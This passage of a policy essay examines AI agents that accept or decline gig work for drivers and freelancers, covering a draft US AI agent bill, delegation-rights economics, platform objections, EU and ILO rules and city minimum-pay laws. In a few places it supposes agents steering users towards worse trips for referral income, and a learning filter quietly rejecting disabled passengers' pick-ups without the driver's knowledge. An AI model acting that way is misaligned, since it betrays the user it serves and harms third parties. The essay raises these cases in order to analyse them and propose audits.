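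Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interface. A driver who wrote a filter for personal use would also have to register, because the draft counts that driver as a provider. Independent bodies could certify agents, and certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complied with its duties. Kolt suggests nearly the reverse, that the law should presume disloyalty and require an explanation. If a certified agent kept choosing $16.50 trips over $18 ones, the FTC would have to overcome the presumption before it could act.

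The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. When setting fines, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a platform that unlawfully blocked an agent with 10,000 users would have committed 10,000 violations. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

Goodman questions whether the FTC would be an independent enforcer after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman also argues that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. An agent's mistake about what its user wanted could therefore be hard to distinguish from deliberate steering.

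### Whether the Act would cover a driver or a freelancer

Warner wrote the bill for consumers. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says it sets out rights and responsibilities for "consumer-facing AI agents" and lists help for workers separately, under measures such as a retraining fund. Drivers and freelancers would have to qualify under definitions that suit shoppers better.

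The first obstacle is that the delegation right applies only to a product, application or service that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. That threshold is equivalent to nearly one in five US adults. Upwork is very unlikely to meet it, so its freelancers would probably gain nothing from the right.

The draft's wording leaves open whom the FTC would count, so it's unclear whether Uber qualifies. Uber might qualify if the platform is the whole marketplace, because passengers would then count. It can't qualify if the platform is the app that drivers use, because 50 million drivers would be more than a quarter of the US labour force.

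The platform's owner must also be a "consumer-facing communications, retail, or information services provider", a category that includes electronic commerce. The draft uses a federal procurement law's definition of electronic commerce, which broadly covers electronic business transactions. Uber sells rides to consumers through an app, so it probably meets this condition, but it could argue that it isn't consumer-facing when it deals with drivers.

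The draft doesn't define "end user". Drivers use the platform in the ordinary sense, but they supply the service that Uber's customers buy, so Uber could argue that only the passenger is an end user. A one-page summary of the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) could support that argument, because it presents the draft as a way to tilt the balance back towards consumers. The list of things an agent may manage is less of a problem, because accepting a trip is plausibly an electronic commerce decision and a freelancer's bid is user-generated content.

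If the driver won on all these points, the agent could accept and decline trips on Uber, and on Lyft too if Lyft were large enough. But the draft gives an agent no greater access than its user has. If Uber doesn't show the driver how it calculated the pay for a trip, it doesn't have to show the agent either. The courier in the earlier example would still lose £2 an hour because of hidden facts, along with any part of the £4 that comes from jobs the platform never offers them.

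The draft's clause on platform-supplied agents would require a platform that connects its own agent to its systems to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. If Uber Assistant drew on demand data that drivers can't see, a rival agent's provider could ask for the same data. Uber would probably be able to refuse by citing the draft's limit on access, which applies to everything in the same section.

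The draft also does not expressly ban platforms from punishing users who delegate to agents. Uber could keep the interface open but offer worse trips to drivers who use it. The requirement for non-discriminatory terms concerns agents' access rather than workers' pay, though drivers might argue that worse trips breach it.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when it makes a mistake. If a freelancer's agent agreed to do a $500 job for $50, the freelancer might have to do the work or accept a bad review.

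Congress could fix much of this by defining end users to include people who find work through a platform, and by prohibiting platforms from penalising them for using an agent. To help freelancers, it would also have to lower the size threshold substantially.

### How a delegation right affects investment

A delegation right might also change how much platforms spend on their own systems. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this with a user, an agent's provider and a platform, each of which makes an investment it can't recover. The user sets up and monitors the agent, the provider adapts it to the platform and makes it safer, and the platform pays for infrastructure, authentication and fraud prevention.

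The user, the agent's provider and the platform together create a value of V = B × U^a × A^b × P^c, where U, A and P are their respective investments, B sets the overall scale, and the exponents a, b and c measure how much each investment matters. The exponents add up to less than one, so returns diminish. Automated use also creates risks for the platform and other people, but these risks shrink as the provider invests more.

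The three parties then bargain over the value. Zhang and Xu divide it by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average value it adds across every order in which the three could join. A party's share therefore depends partly on how much value the other two could create without it. If the platform controls access, the user and provider can create no value without its permission. If the user has a delegation right, the user and provider can still create some value, F, without that permission.

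In the model, the right takes F/3 from the platform and gives F/6 each to the user and the provider, where F is the value the user and the agent could create without the platform's cooperation. If a driver and a filter could create $60 a week without Uber's cooperation, the right would move $20 a week from Uber, with $10 going to the driver and $10 to the filter's provider.

The effects described so far only redistribute money, but the right can also increase the total, because users and providers invest more when they expect to keep more of the return. Mystro's makers, for example, have little reason to spend heavily on connecting to Lyft if Lyft can block the connection a month later, a disincentive economists call the hold-up problem.

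Zhang and Xu illustrate the effects with parameter values they chose rather than estimated from any market. Certified delegation, the arrangement they prefer, protects access only for agents that meet a verifiable risk standard and lets the platform refuse all others.

| Arrangement | Provider's investment | Platform's investment | Total welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | 2.35 | 10.90 | |
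| Platform controls access | 1.01 | 1.16 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User has a delegation right | 1.08 | 1.18 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 1.30 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

A delegation right alone closes little of the gap. Certified delegation does much better because providers must invest heavily to meet the standard. But in this illustration, the best standard is so demanding that providers might need subsidies or other help to meet it. The AI AGENT Act is closer to certified delegation than to a delegation right alone, since it makes access depend on registration, security standards and duties to the user.

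The table also shows the platform investing slightly more when users have a delegation right. This result depends on the model's assumption that F rises with the user's and provider's investments but not with the platform's. The right therefore takes money from the platform without directly reducing what it gains from investing another dollar. The model also assumes that each party's investment makes the others' more productive, so when users and providers invest more, the platform does too.

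A real platform might not respond this way. An agent operating a driver's Uber account relies on Uber's matching and fraud checks. If Uber improved these systems, the agent would become more valuable even without Uber's cooperation. That would strengthen the bargaining position of the driver and the agent's provider, so Uber would have less reason to pay for the improvements. The model also leaves out referral fees and other payments for steering the user, so it can't show whether a right of access would help workers whose agents are disloyal.

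Zhang and Xu conclude that a delegation right works best when users and agents contribute much of the value and can manage without the platform's cooperation, as in shopping. Platform control works better when the platform's infrastructure matters most, or when automation threatens privacy, identity checks or other people, as in messaging. A freelancer's bidding agent resembles the shopping case because much of its value comes from searching listings and matching them to the freelancer's skills. Clients suffer, however, if agents flood them with bids. A driver's agent depends more on the platform, which finds the passenger and handles the payment, and a mistake could leave someone stranded at night. By their reasoning, the freelancer has the stronger claim to a delegation right, but the AI AGENT Act is more likely to cover the driver.

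## The platforms' case against outside agents

Labour platforms object to outside agents partly because an agent affects people other than the worker who installs it. When a filter declines a trip, the passenger has to wait and another driver has to take the trip. Uber made this argument in Brazil in January 2025, in a statement reproduced in Mercado&Consumo's *Cade vai apurar práticas da Uber que restringem ferramentas*. Uber said that it doesn't allow automation that upsets the platform's balance, such as "robots" that act in place of a person, and that using them breaks its General Terms of Use. Lyft's stated rule, which it gave Gibbins in 2019, is that developers need "a formal relationship with Lyft" before they connect to its platform.

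Both rules let the platform decide which agents to accept. They matter more now that the Ninth Circuit has ruled for Perplexity, making it harder for platforms in the western United States to use anti-hacking law against agents.

### Passwords, customer data and fraud

An agent that logs in with a driver's password can do whatever the driver can. It may need only to read and answer offers, but the password can also open the driver's trip history and payment settings. A thief who broke into the agent provider's systems could steal thousands of passwords at once. According to The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Threatens Driver Deactivation Over Third-Party Earnings Apps*, Lyft cited security and the unauthorised sharing of credentials when it warned drivers about outside apps in June 2025. It also told them to remove any devices they didn't recognise from their accounts.

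Lyft could remove much of this risk itself. Many online services let users connect an outside app without giving it a password. The service issues the app a token, a digital key that works only for certain actions and that the user can cancel. A driver's filter could have a token that lets it read and answer offers but not change bank details. Lyft warns drivers about the unsafe method but, as The Rideshare Guy points out, provides no public interface that drivers' tools could use instead.

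The password objection doesn't apply to GigU, which only reads the phone's screen. GigU's *They Don't Want You to Choose Better. We Do* compares the app to a fellow driver who looks at the phone and gives advice. The comparison is fair for a single offer, but a fellow driver wouldn't keep a record of the offers that thousands of people receive.

*Uber acusa rival brasileira de capturar dados em massa* (Silva, 2026) reports that Uber took an accusation against GigU to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, in September 2026. Uber says GigU reads drivers' screens to capture data in bulk and work out how Uber sets fares, violating Uber's trade secrets and passengers' privacy. It also says GigU is preparing to launch its own ride-hailing platform.

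These are allegations by a company that would compete with the new platform. The privacy complaint still deserves an answer, because a driver can't consent on a passenger's behalf to someone storing the passenger's address. Requiring filters to delete addresses after assessing each offer would resolve it. The trade secrets complaint mainly protects Uber, which already shows each driver the expected earnings for their own trips. But if GigU does launch a platform, its drivers will have a new reason to doubt its loyalty, because it would earn money from trips and have the same incentive as Uber to steer drivers towards its own trips.

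Platforms also complain that outsiders profit from a service they didn't pay to build. Uber finds the passengers and processes the payments, and GigU would have little to sell without Uber's trip offers. But drivers who use a filter still pay for Uber's service, because Uber takes a share of the fare on every Uber trip they accept. If the filter sends a driver to a better-paid Lyft trip, Uber loses that income to a competitor. The complaint is stronger against a company that copies Uber's prices to build a rival.

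The fraud objection is plausible but poorly documented for offer filters. Software that can run one account could run 50, and a fraudster could use it to keep fake drivers online or to work under someone else's name. Neither Uber's Brazilian statement nor the reported reasons for Lyft's warnings include a case of someone using a filter this way. Fraud also doesn't require software. In a federal lawsuit that The Rideshare Guy covered in the same newsletter, Uber alleges that a Florida network bribed five drivers to take part in fake crashes. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help platforms tell a legitimate filter from a fraudster's bot. A ban makes that harder because it gives people a reason to hide even legitimate filters, and some tools already avoid detection.

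### What refusals cost passengers and other drivers

In one of Uber's examples, software on the phone of a driver in Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, declined more than 1,100 trip requests in one day. Uber said more than a thousand passengers may have waited longer as a result. But it also complained that such software declines requests within hundredths of a second. If each refusal took a twentieth of a second, all 1,100 would have delayed passengers by a total of 55 seconds, whereas a person who let each offer expire after 15 seconds would have delayed them by more than four and a half hours.

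Passengers can still lose time in another way. Suppose a platform offers each trip to the nearest free driver, then to the next nearest, until someone accepts. If drivers who decide by hand accept a certain badly paid trip 30% of the time, on average about the third driver takes it. If half the drivers then install filters that always decline it, about the seventh driver takes it, and that driver is farther away.

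The time spent answering hardly changes, because on average the same number of people consider the trip as before, and the filters between them decline it almost instantly. The passenger waits longer because more drivers are refusing the trip, and would wait even longer if those drivers refused by hand. Uber is therefore objecting more to the number of refusals than to the automation. Yet in the same statement, Uber described drivers as independent professionals who can cancel any trip when they think it necessary.

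Uber added that other drivers were harmed by missing the 1,100 offers. This is hard to follow, since a platform can offer a declined trip to someone else. Lyft makes a better argument about other drivers. According to The Hustle, its spokesperson said outside apps were "disadvantaging those who follow the rules".

In an invented example, ten drivers share 100 trips, of which half net $10 each and half net $6. If they share the trips evenly, each driver nets $80. If two of them use filters to take only $10 trips, ten each, they net $100 each and the other eight average $75. GigU tells drivers that their extra profit comes from the platforms' "healthy cuts", but here it comes from other drivers. It would come from the platform only if so many drivers refused the $6 trips that the platform had to pay more for them out of its own share.

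Lyft's spokesperson also mentioned automatic cancellations, which do more harm than refusals because the passenger is already expecting a driver. An agent that accepted trips on two platforms and then cancelled the worse one would leave a passenger waiting. A platform could limit cancellations after acceptance, whether by a person or an agent, and still let filters decline offers.

### Lyft and Uber against Mystro

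The legal risks of blocking filters such as Mystro were apparent by 2018. NYU Stern's *Professor Arun Sundararajan discusses the challenges that Mystro* (2018) reproduces comments that the business professor made to WIRED. Sundararajan said that Uber and Lyft each wanted as much of drivers' time as possible, but also wanted to look like companies dealing with independent contractors. Blocking Mystro could also draw antitrust scrutiny, because both companies had market power.

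Lyft blocked Mystro from working with its app anyway, in March 2019. Mystro's maker restored the connection about a week later, but Lyft broke it again. Gibbins describes a driver called Adam who at first blamed Mystro and kept paying for it while it didn't work. His mistake shows that secret interference is a real danger.

The block also made driving less safe. Drivers told Gibbins they liked Mystro because it let them avoid tapping at a phone while driving. Lyft may also have lost some drivers. Gibbins cites figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb showing that daily use of Lyft's driver app on Android phones in the US fell by 18% in the second quarter of 2019. The timing fits, but something else that changed that spring could have caused some or all of the drop.

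In June 2025 Lyft sent formal warnings to drivers it had detected using unauthorised apps and threatened to deactivate their accounts. The policy affected users of Maxymo, Mystro, GigU, Solo and Gridwise. Drivers had good reason to take the threat seriously. In Chicago, fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms were later reinstated, according to city data cited in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). GigU told its users that the warnings were meant to scare them and that no driver had lost an account for using its app, but this is a marketing claim that drivers cannot easily check.

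Uber sent Mystro's maker letters accusing it of breaking Uber's terms and interfering with Uber's relationships with drivers. Briefly's *Rideshare drivers use apps to help them judge*, a summary of a Business Insider report, says Mystro's chief executive was worried about legal action from Uber. An Uber representative said that using outside tools to bypass Uber's system broke its terms and community guidelines.

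### StopClub's complaint in Brazil

The antitrust attention that Sundararajan predicted came in Brazil, over a different app. StopClub, a startup now called GigU, offered drivers an earnings calculator and a function that automatically declined trips. Uber sued to permanently block some of the app's functions, and StopClub says Uber also suggested that drivers uninstall it. The Hustle reports that Uber's suit ultimately failed but doesn't give the court's reasons, so the result is of little help in predicting how a court elsewhere would rule.

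StopClub complained to CADE that Uber was abusing its dominant position. Uber replied that this was a private dispute with no effect on competition, and that there was no evidence the restrictions would threaten StopClub's business. It also said StopClub was inducing drivers to break their contracts, because drivers who let an app capture their screens were improperly sharing Uber's information. StopClub answered that it captured only what drivers could already see and didn't interfere with Uber's systems.

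CADE's investigators opened an inquiry into the complaint on 15 January 2025, Mercado&Consumo reports, and planned to examine both StopClub's tools and the terms Uber sets for drivers. In February, CADE ordered Uber to provide figures on its revenue and active drivers, and to say how many drivers it had banned since 2020 and why, according to WageIndicator. The investigators later closed the case.

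In July 2026, CADE's Tribunal voted unanimously to review the closure of two complaints against Uber, one from StopClub and one from Wexp Soluções Digitais, according to MLex's *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber* (2026). Both concern how Uber treats businesses whose services work alongside its own. The Tribunal can leave the cases closed or order a fuller investigation, so the vote isn't a finding against Uber. Uber filed its accusations about bulk data capture in September, while the review was pending.

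Uber defended restricting the calculator along with the automatic refusals. Because the calculator didn't decline any rides, it couldn't have made passengers wait, so only the argument about screen capture could justify restricting it.

### How a filter could discriminate

Refusals can also break the law. On 9 November 2026 the US Justice Department sued Lyft in federal court in Northern California under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department alleges that Lyft and its drivers routinely refuse to carry blind passengers with guide dogs and people who use folding wheelchairs. The department is seeking $53 million for people who complained (Stanciuc, 2026, *US sues Lyft for $53M over drivers turning away riders with disabilities*).

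The department says Lyft receives thousands of complaints of disability discrimination a year. In its own complaint, the department names 14 passengers, several of whom describe drivers saying "no dog" and driving off. One passenger is David Tatel, a blind judge. In September 2026, according to the complaint, a driver locked the car doors on Tatel and drove away, and Lyft offered a $10 credit. Lyft rejects the allegations and says it has long required drivers to carry passengers with service animals or folding mobility devices, and that drivers who refuse may face permanent deactivation.

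These were human drivers reacting to a dog or a wheelchair. An offer filter can't see either, but it could still turn disabled passengers away by screening trips for hourly pay. Suppose a driver wants at least $30 an hour, and a trip pays $12 for 20 minutes' work, or $36 an hour. Helping a passenger to board and stowing a wheelchair adds six minutes, which cuts the rate to about $27.70. A simple filter wouldn't account for the extra six minutes. An agent that learned from past trips might start declining pick-ups outside a certain clinic because they take longer, and the driver, who asked only for $30 an hour, might never find out.

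Filtering by pick-up area causes a similar problem. A driver who excludes a few streets because trips there pay badly may be excluding a housing complex for disabled people. Filtering by passenger rating could be worse. Gibbins notes that drivers can tell Mystro to reject passengers below a certain rating. If earlier drivers gave a passenger low ratings for bringing a guide dog, the filter could reject that passenger even when the current driver has no such prejudice.

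Lack of intent may not be a defence. Title III also bars transport companies from using eligibility criteria that "tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary to provide the service. It is less clear whether a driver's private filter counts as such a criterion. The Justice Department's suit is against Lyft, so platforms have a legitimate interest in how software on drivers' phones refuses trips.

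That interest is a stronger reason to audit filters than to ban them. A driver who sees a guide dog and pulls away leaves no reliable record of why, but a filter's settings are written down, and its provider could log every refusal with the rule that caused it. A regulator could also test the filter on pairs of similar trips, with one of each pair starting at the clinic, and compare the results. Providers could stop using passenger ratings and ignore boarding times when judging an offer. Platforms could help by paying drivers for boarding time. In the example, an extra $1 would bring the longer trip up to the driver's $30 an hour.

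### The platforms' own agents

Platforms can offer workers an agent that avoids several of these problems. Workers can use Uber Assistant, Lyft's Earnings Assistant and Upwork's Uma without giving another company their password or letting it read their screens. These assistants could also use the platform's own records, such as how long restaurants keep drivers waiting. But a platform has little reason to build an assistant that recommends a rival's jobs.

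In 2019 Lyft already had a feature that automatically accepted Lyft trips, so drivers could take them without touching their phones. That was much of what Mystro offered, but Mystro could also decline trips and switch drivers to Uber, and Lyft blocked it. So Lyft allowed software to answer offers when this kept drivers working for Lyft, but not when it helped them turn Lyft down.

Freelance platforms face too many applications. Suppose 200 freelancers are suited to a job, 20 of them bid by hand, and the client reads all 20 bids. If every freelancer had an agent that bid on each suitable job, the client would receive 200 bids and might still read only 20, leaving 180 unread. This is a good reason to limit bids, but it applies equally to Upwork's own AI assistant, Uma, which also makes bidding quicker. A weekly cap on each freelancer's bids would protect clients regardless of whose software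 wrote them.

Platform-supplied agents bring their own privacy risk. A driver who asks Uber Assistant how to earn another $40 before going home has told Uber roughly how long they are prepared to stay out. A freelancer who asks Uma to draft a bid at $30 an hour, after trying $45, has told Upwork something about the lowest rate they would accept. There is no evidence that either company uses such conversations to set pay or advise clients. But workers can keep this information from the platform by asking an outside agent instead.

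### What narrower access would leave unsolved

Most of the platforms' objections have remedies that stop well short of a ban.

| Objection | Narrower remedy |
|---|---|
| Shared passwords | A token that only reads and answers offers, and that the worker can cancel |
| Passengers' data | Deletion after each offer, and a ban on other uses |
| Fraud | Registration, so that the platform knows which agent is acting and for whom |
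| Cancellations and floods of bids | The same limits for people and agents |
| Discriminatory refusals | Logs of each refusal and its cause, with outside testing |

These remedies would cost platforms money, and someone would have to check that providers complied. They also depend on platforms permitting the tools, because a driver won't willingly use a filter that identifies itself to Lyft while Lyft threatens to deactivate drivers for using one.

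Making a filter secure, registered and well audited would not satisfy a platform whose real concern is that drivers refuse too many trips, because the filter would still decline the $6 trip. A good filter stops tired drivers with 15 seconds to decide from accepting badly paid work by mistake. Platforms benefit from those mistakes, and so do some passengers, who get a cheap ride that no driver would knowingly have chosen.

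A passenger stranded late at night has a serious claim to a ride, but that doesn't mean the nearest driver should provide one at a loss. Uber could require drivers to accept a certain share of trips, though it would then look more like an employer. It could also raise the pay for the trip until someone took it, either by charging the passenger more or by keeping less of the fare.

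## The case for regulating pay and management on the platforms first

An agent can refuse a badly paid job but can't make a platform offer a better one. In the invented courier example, hidden jobs and hidden facts account for £6 of the £7 an hour that the courier loses. Even the best job nets £20 only because the platform chose to pay that much. People who would regulate platforms first therefore think a loyal agent eases the problem without removing its cause. They want laws that limit how platforms set pay, make them explain their software's decisions and guarantee workers minimum pay for their time.

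Some workers earn so little that better choices could hardly help them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux. After expenses, they made under €4 an hour, roughly a third of France's minimum wage. Even if an offer filter raised their earnings by 30%, as Mystro and GigU advertise, they would still earn less than €5.20 an hour.

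In *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli of the campaign group Human Rights Watch argue that a company that controls workers should bear the responsibilities that normally come with control. These include paying for all working time, which often includes the wait between jobs. A worker's AI agent can't secure that pay if the platform doesn't negotiate.

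### Different pay for the same work

The legal scholar Veena Dubal made the best-known version of this argument in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), which draws on several years of research among on-demand workers who were organising. Companies have long charged customers different prices for the same product, and Dubal argues that platforms now do the same with wages, using detailed data to pay people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work. She considers this contrary to the spirit of equal pay laws and proposes restrictions that workers couldn't waive.

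An agent offers little protection against such a system. It can tell which of two offers pays more, but the same undisclosed formula sets both. Without other drivers' records, it can't tell whether a driver across the street would have got £3 more for the same trip.

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of unions, wants the government to end dynamic pay altogether. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay* sets out the TUC's case through the accounts of 11 workers. Mehmet, a London driver, says Uber now offers £6 or £7 for a journey that could once have earned him £15, and gives him about six seconds to decide. Khurram, another Uber driver, describes a 240-mile return job between Heathrow and Birmingham that paid £90. He takes nearly every job because "if I won't accept it, someone else will".

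An agent could work out in time that the Birmingham job pays Khurram 37.5p a mile before fuel and insurance, and decline it. But Uber could then offer the job to the next driver, and Khurram would be waiting unpaid for something better. Sharp also argues that dynamic pay undermines collective bargaining because a union has no wage rate to negotiate over. An agent that chooses well for one driver doesn't give the union that rate.

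The 11 accounts show how dynamic pay feels to people who depend on it, but they can't show that Uber sets pay according to who the driver is, because two drivers may get different offers for similar trips when demand changes within a few minutes. Sharp relies mainly on an Oxford study of Uber drivers' records for evidence that pay fell. A ban on personalised pay would stop a platform from paying Mehmet less because of his past behaviour, but his income could still swing with demand. A published rate would make his income more predictable, though it might also remove the higher fares that draw drivers to busy areas.

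In the US, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced in July 2025, would ban companies from using surveillance data to set individual wages. The EU has chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. The UK's employment legislation of December 2025 helps people with variable hours get secure contracts, but Sharp thinks dynamic pay needs further measures.

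### What the EU directive offers an agent

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, has two main parts, the first of which concerns employment status. Under Article 5, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees have a right to the minimum wage where there is one, so the presumption can raise pay without any agent. It might also make platforms more tolerant of outside agents, since a platform that dictates which apps an independent driver may use creates evidence of control.

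The second part regulates management by software, and most of it covers self-employed people too. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing which kinds of decisions their software makes or supports, including decisions on pay and access to jobs. Platforms must also list the main parameters and their relative importance, and explain how a worker's behaviour affects the outcome. Workers get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

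An agent could use some of this. If declining offers leads to worse offers later, the platform should have to disclose it, and the agent could take that into account before declining. But Article 9 covers only how the system works in general. It doesn't require the platform to warn a courier that tonight's restaurant is running 20 minutes late, so hidden facts would still cost the courier much of the £2. A platform might also describe its parameters too vaguely for an agent to calculate anything.

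More specifically, Article 11 lets workers demand an explanation of any decision that the software takes or supports, including the price of a single job. The explanation would come too late to help with that job, but an agent could learn from it. The article excludes "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, who can include self-employed people selling services to consumers. Some of the freelancers and drivers most likely to use an agent may therefore be unable to rely on Article 11.

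Data portability, in Article 9(6), is the most useful provision for outside agents. Workers have a right to the personal data that their work generates in the platform's automated systems, including ratings and reviews. If a worker asks, the platform must send the data directly to a third party, which could be an agent's provider, free of charge. A courier could share a year of delivery records, which the agent might use to identify slow restaurants. A freelancer could have an agent present their ratings from one platform to clients on another.

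Portability is much narrower than a delegation right. It covers data from work the person has done, which may not include the offers they declined and wouldn't include jobs the platform never showed them. The directive doesn't mention a live feed of offers, and it gives the agent no right to accept or decline anything.

Article 7 bars platforms' automated systems from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while the person is neither offering nor doing work, or trying to predict union activity. They also may not infer a worker's health, beliefs or migration status. These limits would restrict a platform-supplied agent such as Uber Assistant. If a driver mentioned feeling desperate for money, Uber couldn't use that distress to decide what to offer. It is less clear whether a chat with the platform's own assistant counts as a private conversation,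 because the examples in Article 7 are exchanges with other workers and with representatives.

The article also leaves an important gap, because its list does not expressly stop a platform from estimating a driver's reservation wage from the offers the driver accepts and declines. The article does not bind the provider of an outside agent either, though the GDPR would.

Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Article 23 forbids platforms to dismiss workers for exercising their rights under the directive. Drivers would be exercising such a right by having their trip data sent to GigU but not by letting Mystro accept trips, so a platform could probably still threaten to deactivate them for using Mystro, as Lyft has in the US.

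### Few countries have acted

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only four did so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft.

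In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, passed a resolution in September asking the federal government for a bill to implement the directive, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes a draft law that the Czech government has published, whose main provisions should apply from January 2027. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting directives into national law, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Until Germany has a law on platform work, a courier in Berlin can request access to their data under the GDPR, but will struggle to hold a platform to the directive's new duties.

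The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, also adopted a global treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first to set binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States opposed, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

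The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) shares some elements with the directive but requires less. Countries that ratify it must require platforms to give workers clear information about their pay and deductions, and to tell them about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work, and for a review if the platform deactivates them. They can also request their personal data, but the convention doesn't give them the right to have it sent to a third party, which is what an agent's provider would most want.

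The convention requires that employees be paid at least the minimum wage, where one exists. For other workers, governments need only "give consideration" to doing the same. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the text does not settle the disputes over pay and employment status. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification.

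### What happened when cities set minimum pay

New York City began enforcing minimum pay for restaurant couriers in December 2023. The rate is now $22.13 an hour before tips, according to *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026) found that couriers' hourly earnings, including tips, rose from $10.48 to $27.32 between December 2023 and July 2026. That 161% increase is far larger than any offer filter advertises. However, the figure compares two dates without a control group, and some of the rise came from new tipping rules in January 2026.

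Couriers also spent less time waiting. In the first quarter of 2024 they completed 1.89 deliveries an hour, 25% more than a year earlier, while the number logging on each week fell by 9%, according to DCWP. An hourly minimum gives a platform a reason to keep idle couriers off the app, and the platforms did restrict access. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Brings Order to Industry, Data Shows* (2024) describes lockouts and scheduling changes that made life hard for many couriers with no other income. The advocacy group Los Deliveristas Unidos regards the lockouts as retaliation rather than a product of the law.

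Seattle's law, in force since January 2024, sets a minimum for each delivery instead. A platform must pay $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that is more. In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied the law's effects by comparing couriers who had mostly worked in Seattle before the law with couriers elsewhere in Washington State. They used records from Gridwise, an app that tracks gig workers' earnings.

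Base pay per delivery doubled, but a fall in tips offset more than a third of that increase. From the second month, the most active couriers also made fewer deliveries, and their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law. They waited longer between jobs and drove farther to reach them. An and colleagues found no sign that couriers worked fewer hours, though those estimates are imprecise.

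The most likely explanation is that higher pay attracted more couriers. Suppose 100 couriers share 200 deliveries an hour at $6 each, so each courier makes two deliveries and earns $12. If a law raises the pay to $9 per delivery, hourly earnings rise to $18. If anyone can join, couriers keep joining until 150 share the same 200 deliveries and each is back to earning $12. If the platform instead admits only 80 couriers, each makes two and a half deliveries and earns $22.50, while 20 of the original couriers earn nothing. The first outcome resembles what happened in Seattle, and the second resembles what happened in New York. An agent could help one courier find work faster in either city, but it couldn't increase the total number of deliveries.

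Seattle's own study reached a more favourable conclusion. According to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*, the city found that pay had risen to $16 an hour, counting time spent looking for jobs, and that the numbers of couriers and orders had both increased. DoorDash cites a different report that attributes nearly a million lost orders to the law. The records that An and colleagues used end in July 2024, so orders could have recovered later. Their comparison with couriers outside Seattle is still the better evidence of the law's effects in its first six months.

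Customers paid part of the cost. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders. A study of New York's 2019 pay standard for ride-hailing drivers, cited by An and colleagues, found that a 10% rise in price reduces trips on a route by about 6.8%, so passengers would spend about 2.5% more in total. In New York's delivery market, orders have grown from about 2.6 million a week in December 2023 to 3.3 million. Demand therefore did not collapse, though orders might have grown faster without the law.

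Hourly minimums can work differently for freelancers. An and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an online labour market applied minimum hourly wages to randomly chosen job postings. Clients became more selective about whom they hired, and cut the hours per task enough to cancel most of the increase in hourly pay. A new freelancer with few reviews might find no work, however well an agent wrote their bids.

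### Lost access and moving targets

Critics usually object that these laws destroy flexibility. Simet and Bacciarelli reply that many workers have little flexibility, and that someone who chooses when to log on still deserves protection from poverty pay. That is a good answer to platforms that use flexibility to justify not paying for waiting time, but it doesn't address the loss to a New York courier who used to log on after another job and now can't get a slot.

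The number of people affected may be large. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry group, calculates from the city's data that active couriers fell from 87,000 to a low of 59,000, while hourly earnings rose by 86%. The group has an interest in opposing such laws, but its account of fewer couriers making more deliveries fits the city's figures. Supporters of pay floors have to decide whether they prefer 59,000 better-paid couriers to 87,000 badly paid ones. Many of those who left may have earned very little from the apps, but higher average pay does not compensate any who depended on that income.

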